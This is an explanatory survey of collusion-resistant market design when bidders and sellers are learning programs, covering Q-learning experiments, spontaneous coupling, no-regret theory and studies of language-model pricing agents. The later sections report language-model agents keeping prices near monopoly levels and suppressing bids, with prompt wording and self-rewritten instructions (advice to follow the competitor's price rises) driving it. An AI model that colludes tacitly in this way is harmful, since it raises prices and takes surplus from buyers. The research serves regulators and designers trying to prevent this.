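# Designing markets and other environments that resist collusion when every participant is a learning agent

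## What collusion is and what a learning agent does

Collusion-resistant design means setting the rules of an auction, marketplace or other competitive setting so that participants find it hard to stop competing with one another. Auctioneers, regulators and platform operators have long used sealed bids, hidden identities, reserve prices (a floor below which the seller will not sell) and large, infrequent contracts for this purpose. These tools are based on experience with people, who can meet, make promises and break them.

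Many market participants are now programs. Websites sell advertising space in auctions that last a fraction of a second, and one advertiser may enter thousands of them a day, so bidders commonly rely on automated tools (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*). When Google changed the format of its display-advertising auctions in 2019, it was setting rules for this software as much as for the advertisers using it. Rules designed to stop human cartels now govern programs that learn by trial and error, and a designer needs to know which of those rules still work. That depends on what held human cartels together and whether learning programs have any equivalent.

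Participants collude when they jointly maintain an outcome that is better for themselves, and worse for the party the environment serves, than independent competition would give. That party is the seller in an ordinary auction and the customer in a shop. Collusion is explicit when the participants communicate to bring it about. Tacit collusion requires no agreement or communication. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) stress that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, and that it is called collusion because the prices may look like those of a cartel.

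The usual benchmark for "independent competition", and the one used here, is the one-shot Nash equilibrium. This is the outcome in which each participant makes its best response to the others in a single round, with no earlier or later rounds to consider. Its level depends on the rules of the game.

### Auctions and posted prices

*Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 1999) describes four standard auction formats. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. In a descending auction, the price starts high and falls until a bidder accepts it. In the other two formats, which are sealed-bid, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

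Suppose one bidder values a painting at 100 and her only rival values it at 80. In the second-price auction she should bid exactly 100, whatever she thinks the rival will do, because her bid decides whether she wins but doesn't affect what she pays. Bidding 90 would save her nothing against a bid of 80, and it would lose her a good purchase against a bid of 95. She wins and pays 80. In the ascending auction she should be willing to stay in until the price reaches 100. The rival leaves at 80, so she again wins and pays 80. A first-price auction is harder to play. Winning with a bid of 100 would leave her no profit, so she has to bid below her value, and how far below depends on what she guesses the rival will bid. The descending auction poses the same problem.

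Despite these differences, all four formats bring the seller the same expected revenue in the basic theory, which assumes that bidders are neutral towards risk and draw their private information independently from the same distribution. The same logic applies to procurement auctions, in which firms compete to supply a buyer and the lowest offer wins.

Experiments with learning programs often simplify the setting further. Banchio and Skrzypacz use two bidders who both value the object at 1 and can bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The benchmark is for both to bid 0.95, whether the auction is first-price or second-price. Any lower bid is called bid suppression, whatever the cause.

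Shops and online retailers mostly compete by posting prices and letting buyers choose. If the goods are identical, the cheapest seller takes every customer, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until price equals cost. If the goods differ, a more expensive seller keeps some of its customers and the competitive benchmark price is above cost, so a high margin alone is not evidence of collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies a market with two sellers whose goods differ. They earn a margin of about 47 percent over cost at the competitive benchmark, and roughly twice that if they price as a single monopolist would.

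### When a high price holds

Suppose n sellers offer an identical good and have identical costs. If they all charge the same high price, they share a total profit of π per round, so each earns π/n. Any one of them could cut its price slightly and take all of π for one round. The others then retaliate by pricing at cost in every later round, which leaves every seller with zero profit.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the sellers care about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of next round's profit relative to this round's, a number between 0 and 1. A seller that sticks to the high price earns

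π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that cheats earns π once and zero afterwards. Sticking is at least as good when π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π. The π cancels, so the size of the market makes no difference, and what remains is

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 with two sellers and 0.8 with five. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that more sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to lose if the arrangement collapses and can take more from the others by undercutting.

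These thresholds are easy to meet if the discount factor reflects only the interest rate. Five sellers can then hold the monopoly price as long as interest stays below 25 percent per round, and a round lasts only as long as rivals take to react. The textbook chapter *Price Fixing* assumes an annual interest rate of 5 percent and a reaction time of one week, which gives a weekly discount factor of about 0.999. At that value, the condition holds for more than a thousand sellers.

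That is absurd as a prediction. The condition describes when a high price *could* last among rational players, and its derivation assumes away most of what real cartels find difficult. The sellers already know which price to charge, they notice any cut after one round, they all retaliate, and no newcomer enters the market. Relaxing these assumptions in turn gives the four things a human cartel needs: agreement on terms, detection of cheating, punishment, and exclusion of outsiders. For punishment to work, the retaliating firms must also find it in their interest to carry out the threat.

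Competition authorities arrived at much the same list. Verouden (2004), in *The Role Of Market Shares And Market Concentration Indices*, lists the conditions in the European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines: a common understanding of the terms, enough monitoring to see whether firms keep to them, a credible deterrent, and outsiders who cannot upset the result. (New guidelines replace these for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).) The International Competition Network's *ICN Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025) covers the same conditions for agencies around the world, but notes that some agencies do not insist on evidence that firms could detect and deter cheating, because they hold that tacit coordination can occur without either. That minority view may be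 more useful for learning programs.

A group of bidders who collude in an auction, usually called a ring, faces a version of the first need that the formula does not show. Each member privately knows how much it values the object and has reason to misstate that value when the ring divides the gains. Hendricks, Porter and Tan regard this as the main obstacle for legal rings, which have less to fear from the authorities or from cheats.

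Each classic design feature targets one of the four needs. Firms find it harder to agree when they cannot signal to each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the container-shipping case, in which the European Commission made carriers stop publishing non-binding price intentions. Sealed bids make cheating harder to detect, since a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others seeing it at once, and hidden identities make it hard to target the cheat for punishment. Large, infrequent contracts also weaken punishment, because the prize for cheating is big and retaliation has to wait for the next contract. In the formula, longer gaps between rounds mean a lower δ. Easier entry brings in outsiders, and a reserve price has a similar effect, because the seller's refusal to go below it works much like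 a rival bid from outside the ring.

### What a learning agent computes

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the results it gets. Much of the research on collusion uses one simple kind, Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(a) for each action a, its running estimate of what that action is worth in the long run. After taking action a and receiving a payoff r, it revises that one entry:

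new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × [r + δ × max Q].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest result moves the estimate. The term max Q is the highest entry in the table and serves as the estimate of all future payoffs, discounted by δ. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. This exploration is the only way it can discover that a neglected action has become worthwhile.

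A two-action example shows how slow this can be. Two sellers each choose a High or a Low price. If both choose High, each earns 5, and if both choose Low, each earns 2. If they differ, the Low seller earns 8 and the High seller nothing. Low pays more in any single round whatever the rival does, so the benchmark is Low for both. (Rational sellers who could punish each other would be able to hold High at any discount factor of 0.5 or above.)

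Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9, and suppose both sellers have charged High for a long time. The entry for High has settled at 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The entry for Low is 30, left over from some earlier bad spell. Now one seller explores and tries Low while its rival stays at High. It earns 8, the best payoff in the game, and its new entry for Low is

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.9 × 50) = 27 + 5.3 = 32.3.

The seller's estimate for High is still much higher, so it goes back to High. If the rival never changed its price, Low would need twenty such trials to overtake. With ε at 0.05 and random picks split evenly between the two prices, the seller tries Low about once in forty rounds, so twenty trials take about 800 rounds. But the rival is also learning, and it can change the payoffs before the seller finishes those trials.

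This calculation contains very little of the logic of a cartel. The seller has no representation of a rival, let alone of an understanding with one. Of the 53 points in the brackets, 45 come from the value of returning to High next round, as though the price cut could have no consequences. Whether an agent can represent such consequences depends on its memory. The bidders that Banchio and Skrzypacz study have one entry per bid, as in the example, so they cannot condition a bid on the other bidder's previous bid. Calvano and colleagues give their sellers a separate row for every combination of prices in the previous round. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries, and it can hold a rule like "price low after the rival has cut".

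The table can hold such a rule, but the agent may not learn it, or anything stable. Given enough exploration, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in an environment that doesn't change. When several agents learn at once, each agent's experiments change the others' payoffs, and there is no general proof that their policies will settle. In practice they usually do, but slowly. Calvano and colleagues' sellers took 850,000 rounds on average at the middle of the range of settings tested.

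In the textbook cartel, the discount factor δ measures only a rational seller's patience. In the Q-learning update, it also affects how much weight new information gets relative to old, so changing δ changes the speed of learning as well as the value placed on the future. The threshold 1 − 1/n therefore does not apply to Q-learning agents without modification.

A language-model agent works from a written prompt rather than a table. Its operator uses the prompt to describe the market and the goal, usually along with the history of play, and the model writes out its next price or bid. The model's internal parameters normally stay fixed during play, so it learns from results only by reading them. It has already learned about pricing, rivalry and cartels from its training text, and can act sensibly from the first round. It can also use a message channel if the environment has one. Designers have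 to influence the two kinds of agent differently. Idowu and colleagues, for example, translate a fine into a deduction from the reward for agents that learn from a numerical reward, and into operational restrictions, such as the loss of a communication channel, for language-model agents.

### Measuring collusion

Raw profits from different markets are hard to compare, so researchers rescale them. The index that Calvano and colleagues use is

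Δ = (average profit − benchmark profit) / (monopoly profit − benchmark profit).

The index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 when the participants do as well as a monopolist. In the High–Low example, the benchmark profit is 2 and the monopoly profit is 5, so sellers who average 4.4 have an index of 0.8. The index also applies to auctions. In a first-price auction with two bidders who value the object at 1, the index is 0 if both bid 0.95, which earns each of them 0.025 on average, and 1 if both bid 0.05, which earns each 0.475. If both bid 0.50, each earns 0.25 and the index is 0.5.

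A small index value may not be evidence of collusion. Programs of this kind choose from a list of allowed prices, which may not include the exact benchmark price. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, rounding up to the next allowed price alone produces an index of about 0.12 without collusion.

The larger difficulty is that the index measures an outcome, not its cause. Many economists call high prices "collusion" only when a reward-punishment strategy sustains them, meaning that participants cooperate while the others do and retaliate when they deviate. Calvano and colleagues take this view, and an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak gives a good example of why. In that study, Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce held output below the benchmark, which raises prices. They did so even when they had no memory and gave the future no weight, and in those cases they cut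 output more. The threat of retaliation can't explain that result, and the firms had probably failed to learn their best strategy.

Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard algorithms that optimise so badly, which would make the distinction matter less in real markets. That may be optimistic, since a firm has little reason to replace software that earns it more than competition would. High prices harm buyers equally whether or not the threat of punishment sustains them, but the difference matters to the designer because a rule that prevents punishment won't lower prices that don't depend on it.

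## How reinforcement learners come to keep prices high

Researchers have found three ways that pricing programs can come to set prices above the competitive benchmark. Two sellers can learn to retaliate against price cuts, as members of a cartel do. In spontaneous coupling, the sellers' errors in estimating the value of each price become correlated, so they keep returning to high prices together. One seller can also adopt a pattern of prices that makes a high price the best reply for a rival that learns. Hiding rivals' prices makes retaliation harder, but coupling can occur even between programs that ignore those prices.

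Nearly all the experiments use Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) notes that there is no evidence that real pricing software relies on it much. The mechanisms in these experiments are therefore a better guide to real markets than the profit figures.

### Learned retaliation

The case that retaliation keeps prices high rests on simulations by Calvano and colleagues. In each round, two Q-learning sellers set prices simultaneously, remembering only the previous round. Their exploration rate starts high and falls towards zero. A run ends when each seller's preferred response to every possible pair of previous prices has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The researchers varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration declines, and across 10,000 combinations the collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9. In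 the setting they examined most closely, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs.

Researchers tested why neither seller undercut the other by taking the strategies the sellers had settled on and forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Counting those later rounds, the seller that made the first cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. The average loss was 3 or 4 percent of discounted profit.

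Two further findings supported the idea that this was punishment. Sellers that had no memory, or that gave no weight to future profits, earned only a little more than the competitive benchmark. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that sellers might do this to punish a cut, but that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

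Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then froze the strategies so that further learning could not affect the results. They got the same pattern. After a forced undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old path in 1,006. They then ran five tests of whether this was punishment and found no punishment mechanism in any of them.

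In one test, the auditors forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after an undercut, although a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more. In another test, each seller faced a scripted opponent that kept its price high until undercut and then charged the benchmark price from then on. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the sellers had undercut it, and they never restored cooperation. The auditors also measured the correlation between each seller's price and its rival's last price. A best-responding seller would charge more when its rival does, but the correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across sellers.

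The auditors regard their test of the recovery as pivotal. With two frozen strategies and one round of memory, there are only 225 possible situations, and each leads to exactly one other, so the auditors could trace every path. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same long-run prices, so those prices would recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause. In the last test, the auditors wrote genuine punishment rules by hand and fitted them into a table of the same size, which ruled out a limit on what the table could hold.

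Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A forgiving punishment rule would also lead back to high prices from any starting prices. Calvano and colleagues had reported that 92 percent of their runs did so, and took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. The scripted opponent was also unlike anything the sellers had met in training. The tests do show that a drop in prices followed by a recovery is poor evidence of punishment.

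The same goes for the extra price cut after a small deviation. In runs that had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival moved to about 1.54 after any undercut, large or small. A Q-table doesn't represent 1.74 as close to 1.78, so a small cut moves the sellers to a different row, as a large one does, and the prices in such rows tend to be low.

Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92 percent of the audited pairs, in line with the original finding. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each seller's best plan against a rival whose strategy was frozen, allowing the seller to deviate for as long as it liked. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and both sellers were already playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Because sellers could gain this much by deviating, the threat of retaliation isn't what keeps prices high.

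This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that about half their runs reached a Nash equilibrium along the path the sellers followed, with an average loss from imperfect play of 0.2 percent. The auditors explain that the earlier calculation considered one price change followed by the seller's usual play, while theirs allowed a sequence of changes. They had also trained their sellers for a fixed two million rounds, which might have left the sellers' strategies less refined. When they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the available gain fell to 10.4 percent. A gain remained, though its size is uncertain because five pairs is a small sample.

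The audit upheld the findings that prices are high and that undercutting for a single round is rarely profitable. Memory still seems to matter, given how little the memoryless sellers earned. But the audit did not support the idea that a seller learns a punishment strategy it can use against new rivals. The coordination is specific to the pair that trained together. When the auditors paired frozen sellers from different runs, a price-based version of the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop with learning switched on, followed by a partial recovery over tens of thousands of rounds.

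Such an arrangement can last without being in either seller's interest because exploration fades. As random moves become rare, the sellers try only prices close to their usual ones, and the rest of the table keeps its starting values or reflects only a few visits. The sellers never try the profitable plan, so they don't learn its value. Spreading the same exploration over more prices weakened coordination. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 allowed prices to 0.23 with 200.

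### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how learners can sustain high payoffs even when they have no memory of past play and so cannot threaten each other. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each have two dollars, which they can keep or invest in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally regardless of who invested.

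When g = 1.8, each player ends up with 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only Alice invests, she gets 1.8 and Bob gets 3.8. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does, so the competitive benchmark is for both to keep it. Investing is the equivalent of a high price here, because both players earn more if they both do it, even though each could earn more by not doing it.

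Now let two memoryless Q-learners play, each making a random choice 10 percent of the time. The cycle runs as follows.

1. Both invest. Each learner's estimate for investing settles near the long-run value of investing together.
2. Now and then one of them tries keeping while the other invests, and earns 3.8 instead of 3.6. After enough such trials its estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing. Suppose this happens to Alice first.
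3. Alice starts keeping her money. Bob's payoff from investing drops from 3.6 to 1.8, his estimate for investing falls quickly, and he starts keeping too.
4. Both now earn 2. They keep their money almost every round, so their estimates for keeping fall fast. They hardly ever invest, so their estimates for investing barely move and still reflect the time when both invested.
5. The estimate for keeping drops below the estimate for investing, and both go back to investing at almost the same time.

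The error in step 4 sustains the cycle. A learner that invests while the other keeps gets only 1.8, but neither learner tries this often enough to bring its estimate down. Because they return to investing together, the old estimate is then about right. The learners explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's payoffs depend on what both do.

The cause is that the learner updates its estimates for the two actions at different rates. If it explores 10 percent of the time, choosing evenly between the two actions, it takes its preferred action 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, so it updates the preferred action's estimate nineteen times as often. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such unequal rates can produce coupling in any prisoner's dilemma, for a broad class of algorithms that includes Q-learning.

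More exploration narrows the difference. For their game, coupling can persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8, the threshold is an exploration rate of two thirds, far higher than anyone would normally use. At g = 1.1, it is just under 10 percent, so the learners in the example would end up keeping their money. Coupling is easiest to sustain when undercutting offers only a small advantage. Below the threshold, the outcome also depends on the learners' starting estimates, some of which still lead to the benchmark.

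These formulas describe idealised learning, in which updates are tiny and very frequent and both players start with the same estimates. When the players start with different estimates, the system is chaotic, but in simulations the share of time they spend cooperating stays close to the predicted share.

The same mechanism works on prices. Banchio and Mantegazza take two sellers with no costs, each of which can charge 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, the cheaper seller serves all of it, and equal prices split it. Each seller's profit is then:

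| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The low price earns more in both columns, so the benchmark is 0.5 for both sellers. Suppose the sellers give future rounds no weight, so that each estimate is a running average of recent profit at that price. After a long spell at the high price, both sellers estimate its value at 1. Suppose also that lucky experiments with undercutting have raised both sellers' estimates for the low price to 1.1, and that the learning rate is 0.1.

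Both sellers switch to 0.5 and earn 0.625. Their estimates for the low price fall to about 1.05, then 1.01, then 0.97. After three rounds, the estimate for the low price is below the estimate for the high price, which is still 1, so the price war ends. Neither seller learns that charging 2 while its rival charges 0.5 would earn nothing. Later experiments raise the estimate for the low price again, and the cycle repeats.

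Now suppose each seller updates both estimates every round, using the profit that the price it didn't charge would have earned against the rival's actual price. While both charge 2, the estimate for the low price rises towards 1.25, so they switch to it. Once both charge 0.5, the estimate for the high price falls towards zero, so they stay at the low price. Learning about both prices at the same rate removes the coupling. A market operator can help equalize the rates by telling participants what the prices they didn't charge would have earned.

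None of this involves retaliation. The sellers need no record of a rival's price, and the discount factor can be zero. Banchio and Mantegazza find that the same process can also lead bidders to divide a set of advertising keywords between them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that it may be how their pairs of sellers first reached high prices, which then became fixed as exploration stopped. That is plausible but untested, since the coupling model leaves out memory, which their sellers have.

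### High prices without threats

In both mechanisms so far, a seller could profit by changing its behavior but has failed to find the change, though for the first mechanism this depends on the audit's interpretation. This fits a common view among economists that high prices require either threats or mistakes. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which prices are high without either.

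In the model, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and total demand is fixed at 1 for any price up to a maximum of 1. The competitive price is therefore close to zero, and the monopoly price is 1. The first seller commits to a *no-regret* algorithm. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned from the best single price, given what its rival charged, and a no-regret algorithm brings average regret per round down to zero in the long run, whatever the rival does. The second seller commits to drawing its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the first one charges, so it cannot threaten its rival.

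Suppose the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it wins the customer with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. These earnings are highest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret algorithm learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The second seller wins whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition should bring the price close to zero.

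The second seller can do better by choosing its price at random so that the probability of it exceeding p is c/p, for p between some constant c and 1, with the remaining probability on a price of exactly 1. The first seller then earns the same amount, p × c/p = c, at any price in that range, so a slight adjustment to the distribution is enough to make it prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts that price most of the time and earns c ln(1/c), which is largest when c = 1/e. Each seller then earns 1/e, or about 0.37, and the average price is about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same values numerically, on grids of up to 200 prices. Their proof covers any second seller that does at least as well as random pricing, but it guarantees a much smaller share of monopoly profit.

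The outcome is stable because neither seller gains by switching to any other algorithm. The second seller never reacts to the first, so the first does best by charging the most profitable price in every round, which its algorithm learns to do. For the second seller, the argument requires the stricter condition that the first seller's algorithm has no *swap regret*, which means that for each price it used, no other price would have done better over the rounds in which it used that one. Against such an algorithm, no pricing program beats the right fixed distribution of prices by more than an amount per round that shrinks to zero over time.

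If the second seller made a lasting price cut, the first would lower its price too, because doing so had become more profitable and not to discipline the second. A competitive seller should do the same. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the traditional American approach to price-fixing as a ban on backroom deals. This pair would comply with that ban and with a broader one that also covered algorithms that encode threats.

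The construction depends on the two sellers using different kinds of algorithm. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, earlier work by Hartline, Long and Zhang and by Chassang and Ortner shows that prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two *mean-based* no-regret learners, which almost never charge a price that has clearly done worse on average than another. Certifying that one seller's algorithm is well behaved therefore does little to predict the market price unless one also knows which algorithm the other seller uses.

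### Learners that cannot collude

In their analysis of coupling, Banchio and Mantegazza show that a learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate will learn a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do, even if its opponents use quite different algorithms. If the dominance is only weak, the opponents must also keep trying every action occasionally. Most pricing games have no dominant strategy, so Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating inferior actions. In these games, every participant must update its estimates for all actions at the same rate and explore only a little. In a market with 100 allowed prices and a cost of 2 per unit, such sellers end up at one of the two competitive prices, about 2.03 or 2.13.

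Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove a broader theorem in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. They first show that low regret is not enough to prevent collusion when regret is measured only against fixed prices. Two sellers can move together between a high price and an occasional much higher one without regret, because neither would have earned more by holding any fixed price. Some no-regret algorithms would sustain this at arbitrarily high prices, although the standard ones they simulated settled at the benchmark.

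The condition that does work is mild. Price a is *δ-dominated* by price b if a has done at least as well as b in at most a fraction δ of the rounds so far. If δ is 0.01, for example, a has done worse than b in at least 99 percent of rounds. An agent is *domination-avoiding* if, for any tolerance ε above zero, there is some δ above zero such that the agent plays δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of rounds in the long run, whatever the other participants do. Such an agent learns to drop prices that have almost always done worse than some particular alternative.

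By the theorem, when every participant is domination-avoiding, they all stop playing any action that repeated elimination would remove. In the kind of market Calvano and colleagues used, with two identical sellers and differentiated goods, elimination starts with the highest and lowest prices. The highest price earns less than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so both sellers abandon it. The next-highest price made sense only against a rival charging the highest, so they abandon it too, and so on down. Prices that are too low are eliminated in the same way, from the bottom up. The remaining prices are within two grid steps of the competitive price, and the sellers charge them in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

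The pricing result is limited to two sellers with equal costs and equally good products, who choose from a finite list of prices that spans the benchmark. Both sellers must also be domination-avoiding, which excludes the seller with a fixed distribution in the previous section, because it keeps charging prices that its rival nearly always undercuts. The result describes long-run behavior but does not specify how long that behavior takes to emerge.

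Many standard algorithms meet the condition, including all mean-based and all no-swap-regret learners. An algorithm with a finite memory of past prices also meets it if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each situation it remembers. EXP3 meets it too, although it observes only the payoff of the action it took. It gives more weight to results from actions it rarely takes, so an algorithm's designer can correct the bias behind coupling even where the market doesn't reveal what other actions would have earned.

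Nisan and Zerah attribute collusion by Q-learning sellers to foresight: the sellers learn that a price cut leads to a price war, so they give up the immediate gain. The audit makes this doubtful as a general account, because the same sellers overlook plans that would pay in the long run. Foresight also can't explain the two-price example, where the sellers give the future no weight yet spend much of their time charging 2, which earns less than 0.5 would in every round. They fail the condition because they seldom observe what the other price would have earned.

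### Faster learners

Slow learning was long a reason to doubt that these results matter in practice, since a million hourly price changes would take more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. The method uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price in a given situation and another to choose prices. A result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the program learns where exploration is most useful. The program reached high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly pricing.

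The sellers learned quickly, but the prices they reached were less impressive. The collusion index averaged about 0.3 across 100 runs, ranging from 0.1 to 0.6. That average is below the score of about 0.4 that sellers would get by choosing prices uniformly at random.

Frick then repeated the forced-undercut test. The undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases, and in those the rival cut its price sharply for one round before both prices gradually recovered. When the undercut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The unprofitable share was 41 percent after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the benchmark, so the 36 percent is not a clean measure of learned punishment. The response patterns are better evidence. In one run Frick examined in detail, prices recovered after small deviations but settled near the competitive level after large ones,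 a more selective response than most of the audited Q-tables showed.

It is still unclear whether this is retaliation in the full sense. Frick found that 83 percent of the unprofitable undercuts remained unprofitable when repeated for five rounds, but did not calculate the best possible plan against each rival, which is the test the Q-learning sellers failed. The study also did not pair sellers from different runs. Possnig has proved that certain actor-critic algorithms converge to collusion, but Frick notes that those proofs don't cover the large neural networks and randomised prices used here. Nisan and Zerah's theorem is no reassurance either, since soft actor-critic also accepts lower profit now for higher profit later.

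Frick also tried another widely used method, proximal policy optimisation. It reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds, roughly seven months of hourly pricing, by charging high prices unconditionally, with no punishment.

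## How language-model agents come to keep prices high

The sellers in the previous section needed thousands of rounds, often hundreds of thousands, to settle on a price. A language-model agent already knows something about markets and can adjust to a competitor after reading a few rounds of history, so slow learning is no longer a reason to doubt that such agents could keep prices high in practice. Their prices also depend on the wording of the instructions, the way the operator presents the history, and messages from other agents, none of which has a counterpart in a Q-table. An operator can also train the model further on its market results, in which case it learns by trial and error, as the earlier sellers did.

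### The wording of the prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The prompt gave each agent its unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy, but did not explain how demand worked. In every round, each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that the rival was a program. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

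The researchers instructed every agent to maximise long-run profit and then varied a few lines of the prompt. In the profit prompt, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the undercutting prompt, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

The original experiments used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now outdated. In 21 runs with each prompt, it set prices above the competitive benchmark of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, against a monopoly price of 1.92, and the average profit corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents with either prompt always answered that undercutting sells more,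 so the agents with the profit prompt did not lack the information in the undercutting prompt.

Rational sellers who care less about the future find collusion harder to sustain, so the researchers also tried telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. Telling agents to be impatient evidently doesn't have the same effect as lowering their discount factor.

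Fish and colleagues tested whether worries about price wars affected prices by rewinding the runs to various early rounds and replacing an agent's notes with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change is about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, so the notes influence prices, but the effect of one sentence is small compared with the gap between the benchmark and the prices the agents reached.

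In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the collusion index, calculated from average profit, was about 0.43. That is well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result with the same prompt, but still far from competitive.

They also tested GPT-4 in a repeated first-price auction with two bidders who valued the object equally. When the prompt reminded the agents that higher bids win more often, they bid close to their full value and earned almost nothing, as in the benchmark. When it instead reminded them that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned an average of 11.5 percent of the object's value per round. The seller therefore collected about 77 percent of the value, and the collusion index was about 0.23. Changing one clause in the prompt moved the agents from competitive bidding to clear bid suppression, though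 each prompt was run only 12 times.

### What the operator shows the agent

Two firms can use the same model and still get very different prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started from an agent like the one Fish and colleagues built, which reads the raw history and sets a price every round, and changed its set-up piece by piece. They used newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the market with differentiated goods, the unmodified agent priced at about the monopoly level.

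Making the agent choose from a fixed list of prices, or give a probability for each price, changed little. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the raw history with a summary roughly halved a price-based version of the collusion index. When the researchers combined both changes with probabilities that the agent revised only every 50 rounds, the index fell to 0.13. They ran each version five times and individual runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

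The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents saw raw histories and their rival's prices, at least 96 percent of the notes were about the rival, such as how to avoid a price war or hold a high price for the rival to follow. When they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, at most 6 percent were, and the agents wrote mainly about which of their own prices had been profitable.

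The contrast was just as sharp when the goods were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market, a setting where most standard learning algorithms end up pricing near cost. Agents that read raw histories left buyers with 15 percent of the available surplus, while agents that worked from summaries of their own results left them with 95 percent.

### Prompts that software writes

Operators increasingly let a model improve its own instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested how this affects a two-seller market run by GPT-5.2. Both sellers received the same strategic advice. After they played 30 rounds in each of four markets, an optimising model read their records and rewrote the advice. This process ran three times. Tian barred the optimiser from including specific prices or turning the prompt into a secret channel.

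Prices were already above the benchmark before optimisation, and total profit did not change significantly afterwards. But prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The sellers behaved similarly in four markets that were not used in the optimisation. The revised advice was to keep a stable discount relative to the competitor, raise prices when the competitor does, and avoid ties.

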